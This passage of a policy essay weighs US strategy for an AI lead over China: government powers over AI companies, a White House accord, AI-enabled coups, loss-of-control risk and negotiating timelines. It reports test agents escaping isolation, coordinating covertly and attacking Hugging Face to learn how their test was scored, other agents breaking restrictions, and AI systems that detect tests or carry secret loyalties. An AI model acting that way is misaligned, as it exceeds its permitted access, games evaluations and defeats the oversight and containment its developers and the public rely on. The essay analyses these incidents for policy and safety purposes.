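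Export controls can serve the same purpose. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says that earlier in 2026 the administration imposed them on a leading AI company with little or no justification. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has vowed to use them and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Cato objects that a company has nothing to challenge in court, because no statute sets the threshold for such penalties and the government doesn't have to publish its reasons. Cato is a libertarian think tank that distrusts most regulation, but people who want strict regulation also have reason to worry, because a president who wanted AI companies to go faster could use the same powers to punish one for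 slowing down.

The government could also buy control. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns a stake and sees these stakes as bids for control. The Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes, and Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, thinks the likely justifications don't hold up. Michael opposes nationalising AI companies or taking part ownership of them. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

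A president who tried to seize an AI company outright would probably need a new law. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The ruling came eight weeks after the seizure, which was fast for a court but would be a quarter to a half of the lead measured in 2026.

The table gives a rough division of these powers. Nobody has tested most of them on an advanced AI system.

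| Decision | The company | The president | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the lead for defence** | Can offer its models or refuse | Can buy them and demand priority for defence orders | Can pay for it or forbid it |
| **Share it abroad** | Can sell access or release a model | Can block exports, but has no clear power to give a company's model away | Can require licences; the Senate can approve a treaty |
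| **Pause** | Can stop its own work | Can apply pressure, but has no clear power to order a general pause | Can require one by law |

A deal with China would need powers held by both the US government and the AI companies. If the government promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner proposes, it would be promising something that belongs to the companies' shareholders. It could pay the companies or change the law, but it would have to do so before China could rely on the promise.

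In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and Michael is vice chair. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Trump described its job as making sure America keeps leading the world, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That description does not cover deciding what to do with the lead.

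### The White House accord

The closest thing to a common set of rules for the leading companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of control:

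1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

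Trump calls the accord morally binding, but it is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The signatories will meet to write their own standards. The accord could still matter legally, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), because voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. After an accident, a company without the controls described in such commitments might find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

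The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

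These checks could do real good, but a company could pass all of them while training its next model as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers requires a company to pause, to hold back a dangerous model, or to tell the government how far ahead it is.

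### A small group

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler might never face such a refusal.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two both obey is 64%. Real commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other, and some coups succeed because everyone expects them to. Even so, a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer who could refuse.

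In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways a small group could take power, even in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design to gain power step by step.

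A larger lead over China makes the third route easier. If the leading American project is a year ahead of every foreign rival, and no other American company is close behind, its managers also have AI a year ahead of anything available to Congress, the courts and most of the army. Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower "*internal* dictators".

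Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow rules against helping anyone seize power, and that independent auditors search the systems for secret loyalties. It also proposes that companies give several groups access to their best models, rather than just one. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI would not affect every critical system.

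Each of these has weaknesses. Most people would agree that an AI should refuse to help with a coup, but in a disputed election both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the AI would have to decide which is right. Anyone able to retrain it could also remove the rule. Auditors might miss a secret loyalty because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Giving more people access to the best models also gives Chinese spies more people to target, so a government that puts the race first will be tempted to restrict access.

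Measures against one possible usurper can strengthen another. Michael has warned against leaving too much power with a small group of AI executives, and a president could reduce that danger by taking more control of their companies. The president would then have the executives' power as well as command of the army. Competition between several companies limits both dangers to some extent, because no single company or official controls all the leading systems. A single national project, like the one the USCC recommended in 2024, would remove this protection.

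These arguments assume very capable and very widespread AI. Today's systems cannot run a ministry or police a city, and armed forces take years to adopt new technology. That leaves time to write the rules, but those in charge may become less willing to limit their own power as AI makes that power more valuable.

### The AI systems themselves

A person can control the lead only if the AI obeys someone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence involves three risks. The United States could lose the race, or the race could lead to war, as in earlier arms races. The third risk, which is new, is that people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country wins. They call any analysis of the race that omits this risk "drastically incomplete".

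Rendall and colleagues begin with how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system gets rewards for behaving as its trainers want. This shapes its behaviour, but the trainers can't easily tell what goal lies behind it, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A system might therefore pass every test and then behave very differently in the outside world. It could do great harm without hating anyone. The paper quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric project. Having more resources and staying switched on will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of shutting it down.

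Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

A race would make the problem worse by leaving less time for safety research and drawing money and people away from it. Secrecy makes public debate harder, and rivals are less likely to work together on safety. The least careful developer may also decide the outcome, even if everyone means well. Suppose five developers each have an unsafe system and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. The competition that protects against a coup therefore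 makes this kind of accident more likely.

Rendall and colleagues base part of their case on evidence that existing systems knowingly break rules to pursue a reward. Their sources include the reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

#### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

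Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Both the isolation and the monitoring meant to detect a breach had failed. Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

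These incidents are good evidence that leading developers do not yet reliably contain their agents, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The Hugging Face agents were taking part in a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them, even though Hugging Face was not a permitted target. METR describes them as motivated by a test score and mentions no wider plan for power. People discovered the attack and stopped it. A superintelligence might have better goals than these agents or much worse ones, and developers may have better methods of containment by the time they build one. But the incident weakens the assumption that a developer would notice quickly if its systems got out.

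Michael called the attack concerning but said he didn't know what kind of regulation would have stopped it. A rule requiring test agents to be isolated might well have made no difference, because OpenAI thought they already were. An outside expert who tried to break the isolation before the test might have found the gap, and this is roughly what the accord's auditors are meant to do.

### Slowing down while ahead

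Advocates of racing can accept all this and still want a larger lead, because it would leave more time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's version of this plan assumes Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They say the current administration instead seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims.

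The argument for a larger lead is sound only if the leader slows down while it is still ahead. A country that keeps racing until its rival catches up gains no time for safety, however large its lead once was. In the United States today, this means companies would have to slow down, even when their nearest competitor is another American company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training and use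 of its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. Two weeks is about 6 to 12% of a lead of four to eight months, and the August pause delayed OpenAI by less than that because it covered only some of its training. But the companies stopped after something had visibly gone wrong, and mainly to repair their security. Stopping for a year because of a danger nobody has yet seen would be much harder to explain to investors.

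The government ordered none of these pauses. In late September, CBS News reported, Trump said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and in early December iDNES.cz still described him as believing that nobody can hold back AI development. But Michael, one of his officials, has suggested that companies could voluntarily stop some of their work while they try to understand the risks better, according to BOL News. A serious argument for Trump's refusal is that a national slowdown would let China catch up if China kept going. The same argument would apply to a two-year lead, though, so an administration that will not slow down with a short lead would need some other reason to do so with a long one.

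If a president wanted American companies to slow down together, antitrust law would be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. But Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president initiate a voluntary agreement between companies that protects those who keep to its terms from antitrust claims. As Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains, the attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive method would reasonably work. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement, so China could see what the companies had promised. Trump has authorised the exemption twice in his second term, once to expand munitions production and once to expand the supply of nuclear energy. The law doesn't obviously prevent him from using it to slow an industry down.

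## What a complete strategy would have to state

A president with the legal power to slow American companies down would still have to decide when to use it and what to ask of China in return. Gwern suspected that governments would settle for an easier stopgap instead. Stopgaps are most tempting when nobody has prepared for a hard decision. The argument for racing leaves at least ten hard decisions open.

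### Ten decisions

1. What lasting arrangement with China does the strategy aim for? Without an end state, officials cannot tell whether a use of the lead has worked or when to stop.
2. How does the government measure the lead, and who certifies the result? Estimates for 2026 run from about four months to eight, so officials could otherwise pick the number that suits the policy they already prefer.
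3. How long will the lead last? A government that has no estimate may start steps it has no time to finish.
4. Which use of the lead does the government choose, and which does it rule out? Otherwise one agency might sabotage Chinese data centres while another asks China to reveal where they are.
5. What does it offer China, and what does it do if China refuses? China cannot accept terms it has never heard, and after a refusal an unprepared government would have to improvise when both sides are most afraid.
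6. Which events count as signs of sabotage or attack, and what is the response? Without agreed signs, a president might mistake a power failure for an attack, or an attack for a power failure.
7. What must allies do, and what do they get for it? Chip controls depend on allied companies turning away Chinese customers, which they have little reason to do for nothing.
8. Who has the authority to carry out each step? The president may otherwise promise China something that only Congress or the companies can deliver.
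9. What must developers show before they build a more capable system? If nobody sets a standard beforehand, the least careful developer will in effect set it.
10. What happens if the lead ends early or never appears? A plan that works only with a long lead gives a government with a short one nothing to do except race harder.

According to Rhodium Group's *the real stakes of the ai race*, no government or company in the race has a clear vision of what winning looks like. That is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, but it is true of both governments. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November, China announced that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability means that neither side could gain by striking first.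 If the two governments mean something similar here, they have begun to define an end state.

Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. That seems to rule out an international authority like the one in the Baruch Plan, though perhaps not a deal between Washington and Beijing. A strategy should describe its end state specifically enough for people to tell whether it has been reached. Washington could say, for example, that it wants both countries to have advanced AI, neither to be able to disarm the other, and each to inspect the other's largest data centres.

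For the second decision, the obvious certifier is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, let it advise senior officials directly, and place its staff inside the leading companies, where it could test American models before release. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate what Chinese companies are holding back. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides which chips China may buy, so a second assessor with no part in that policy would be useful. The choice of assessor can determine which policy the government follows. If a rule in spring 2026 had required Washington to open talks once its lead fell below six months, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would have triggered it, but CAISI's estimate of eight months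 would not have.

The same think tank report addresses the ninth decision by proposing that the government set thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, better defences or wider use of existing AI. Illustrative thresholds in the version of the recommendations on Noahpinion include a system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and an incident that does more than a set amount of harm. The think tank's researchers are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. A strategy would also have to state whether a threshold still applies when China is only weeks behind, because a threshold that officials would drop then is a weak condition.

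A complete offer to China would specify what China could do to get US restrictions on advanced AI chips lifted, and who has the authority to lift them. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of these chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing see divisions within the administration behind the latest chip limits, which gives them a reason to rely on Trump personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but he has only two years left in office.

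### A 12-month lead, step by step

The durations in this example are illustrative. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead, so that China will reach today's American capability in a year. The United States spends three months testing its new system and six months deploying defences, such as repairs to the computer networks that run power stations and hospitals. China then takes two months to discover the lead and make its first reply. If these steps happen one after another, they take 11 months, which leaves one month for negotiation.

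A month is very little time to negotiate a deal from nothing. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. But American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, because they had been arguing about a test ban since 1958 and knew where they disagreed. The Pentagon's research agency had also started Project Vela to detect Soviet tests, a program that Fist and his colleagues consider a model for AI verification. A month could therefore be enough to finish a deal that both governments had already prepared.

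The table shows how many months would remain for negotiation with shorter and longer leads, and with some of the steps done in parallel.

| How the steps are arranged | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One after another** | None (7 short) | 1 | 13 |
| **Testing, then defences; China replies meanwhile** | None (5 short) | 3 | 15 |
| **All three at once** | None (2 short) | 6 | 18 |
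| **Talks start at China's first reply, while the other work goes on** | 2 | 10 | 22 |

Doing everything at once saves five months, but the United States would be fielding defences that rely on an untested system. If tests found a serious fault at the end of the third month and fielding had to start again, the work would take at least nine months. A 12-month lead would then leave at most three months for talks, instead of six.

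Starting talks as soon as China first replies saves the most time, but China might answer with a cyberattack while American networks are still weak. A government might prefer to keep quiet until its defences are ready, but it cannot control when China finds out. Early discovery could also shorten the lead. If China learned of the lead after two months and then worked twice as fast, it would do the remaining ten months of work in five. The lead would end after seven months, with testing finished but only two-thirds of the defences in place.

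Which uses are still possible depends on these numbers. The next table assumes that the steps follow one another.

| Use | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop China's programme** | Only with almost no defences against retaliation | Possible, with a month to make China give in | Possible, with about a year to make China give in |
| **Deny chips and knowledge** | Only through controls already in force | New controls might have some effect | New controls have time to work |
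| **Trade for verified limits** | Only if both sides agreed the terms beforehand | A deal that both sides have prepared | A new deal, and time to build some monitoring equipment |
| **Slow down for safety** | Four months, with no new defences | Four months, or more if defences wait | Up to 16 months |
| **Grow richer and better defended** | One-sixth of the defences | All the defences | All the defences, and time for more |

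With four months, the United States could do little that it had not prepared in advance. Preparation would also gain time. If the United States fielded half of its defences before the lead began, the 12-month case would leave four months for talks instead of one. That is the same gain as a lead three months longer, and it does not require taking anything from China.

Something like this may already have happened. In August 2026, Fist and his colleagues put the American lead at about eight months. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Half the lead had therefore gone by the time their advice appeared, which left about four months to strengthen American defences.

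They also think that Washington could extend the lead to more than two years. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months, by an industry estimate, and tighter chip controls would add "several months". With a starting lead of eight months plus those seven, chip controls would have to add at least nine more to reach two years, so the forecast looks optimistic. On Noahpinion they concede that theft could wipe out even a two-year lead, so the tenth decision is as important for a long lead as for a short one. A 24-month lead that began in January 2027 would end in January 2029, when a new president would take office.

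### Planning for several futures

Nobody knows which of these cases will arise, or whether AI will make a lead as valuable as advocates expect. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, propose a way to plan despite this uncertainty. They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or to "bounded and jagged" systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others? Is it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

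| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to catch up** | 1. An arms race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project | 2. The United States is alone in front and can afford to slow down |
| **Superintelligence, easy to catch up** | 3. Superintelligence spreads, so resilience matters most | 4. The United States is alone in front, but only briefly |
| **Bounded AI, hard to catch up** | 5. A long contest in research and industry | 6. A comfortable American lead |
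| **Bounded AI, easy to catch up** | 7. A race to spread AI through the world | 8. AI spreads like most earlier technologies |

A government would choose the world it considers most likely as its base case and test every policy against it. It would then identify which policies also work in other worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change, such as faster copying of American breakthroughs or a shift in Chinese investment.

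The national project that the USCC recommended in 2024 might make sense in World 1. In World 3, a single national champion would add little security, because others would quickly copy whatever it built. Washington would push export controls to the limit in World 1, but in World 7 they might hold back the spread of American AI while China copied it. Repairing computer networks is useful in all eight worlds.

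On the evidence of 2026, catching up looks fairly easy and China does not seem to be racing to AGI. That points to World 4 or World 8 as the base case, depending on how far AI progress goes. But even the most likely world can be unlikely. If a planner gives superintelligence a 50% chance, easy catching up 70%, and a Chinese race 30%, and treats the three as independent, World 4 and World 8 each have a chance of only about 25%. World 1, which many advocates of racing plan for, has a chance of 4.5%. It could still deserve a good deal of attention, because mistakes there would do so much harm.

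One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start "overnight", so a plan for World 2 has to include a plan for World 1. In the worlds where the United States gets superintelligence first, they say Washington would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it, but they do not say how it should decide. Their definition of success includes security, prosperity, democratic values and a continued American advantage over China, but it does not describe a settlement that China might accept.

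### What to fix now and what to leave open

The United States can settle five parts of its strategy now because they don't depend much on which scenario occurs: the end state it seeks, the uses of its lead it rules out, who certifies the lead, which signs would indicate an attack, and who has authority to act. How it uses the lead, how much it offers and how fast it develops AI do depend on the scenario, so it can write those parts as conditional rules.

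For example, if the certified lead is under six months, Washington might immediately offer China equal limits and mutual inspection. If the lead is six to 18 months, it might test its system first and open talks as soon as China replies. If the lead is longer than 18 months, it might slow down on its own and offer China more chips in return for inspections. All three rules could aim for the same end state. If the assessors disagree, the government could plan for the shorter estimate. That might waste part of a long lead, but it would make the government less likely to leave steps unfinished.

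The government needs a different test for decisions it must make today, before it knows which rule will apply. The Institute for Progress report sets five criteria. A policy should address only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appear. It should also not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. Research on verification does well on this test. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it, and no method is mature. If nobody funds this work now, no later president will be able to offer China reliable inspections at short notice.

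A rival can try to exploit conditional rules. If American offers became more generous as the lead shrank, China would have a reason to make its models look better than they are. If the United States promised to slow down once its lead was long enough, China could hide its best models to make the lead look longer. The rules therefore need to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as private tests and chip counts, and the government has to decide how much of the rules to publish.

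### What to publish and what to keep secret

Assurance works only if China knows about it. The United States should therefore publish, or at least share with Beijing, the end state it wants, the uses it has ruled out, its basic offer and the safety conditions. Other parts of the strategy would be less useful if China knew them, such as those covering the weak points in American networks and how intelligence agencies learn what Chinese companies have built.

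Deterrence needs some disclosure and some secrecy. A vague threshold deters poorly, so Washington should say which attacks on its data centres it would treat as serious, but it can keep its planned response secret. Britain similarly discloses that the prime minister writes letters to its submarine commanders but keeps their contents secret.

Deciding whether to publish the size of the lead is harder, because either publishing or hiding it could alarm China. The government could publish a rough range and its method for estimating the lead, and give Beijing more detail only in return for similar detail about Chinese models.

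More openness doesn't always make restraint easier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies race while their work adds to the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for proof. With moderate trust, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, and only much faster detection makes one possible again. With low trust, the race always ends in disaster in the model.

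The model is about two companies, and governments have other ways to put pressure on each other. But it suggests that without quick and reliable inspections, announcing a willingness to stop may lead both sides to wait.

Congress could make a public promise harder for a later president to break by banning the ruled-out uses by law or by attaching conditions to funding for AI projects. Secret plans must at least be consistent with the public ones. If the US government secretly planned for a use it had publicly ruled out, a single leak would destroy the promise's credibility, and Chinese spies would have good reason to look for such plans.

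American law already provides a format for a partly public strategy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a section of the annual defence authorisation act reproduced by AGORA, set up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, develop ways to defend against it, and work out how commanders could override AI systems. The Pentagon must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. It may put some in a classified annex but must publish the rest.

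That report could help a strategy state the signs of an attack and the safety conditions for military use. But the act does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee will first have to define it. Its listed members are defence officials and officers, and no seat is reserved for the State Department, the Commerce Department or the AI companies. The members can describe what China might do with AGI, but they have no authority to make China an offer.
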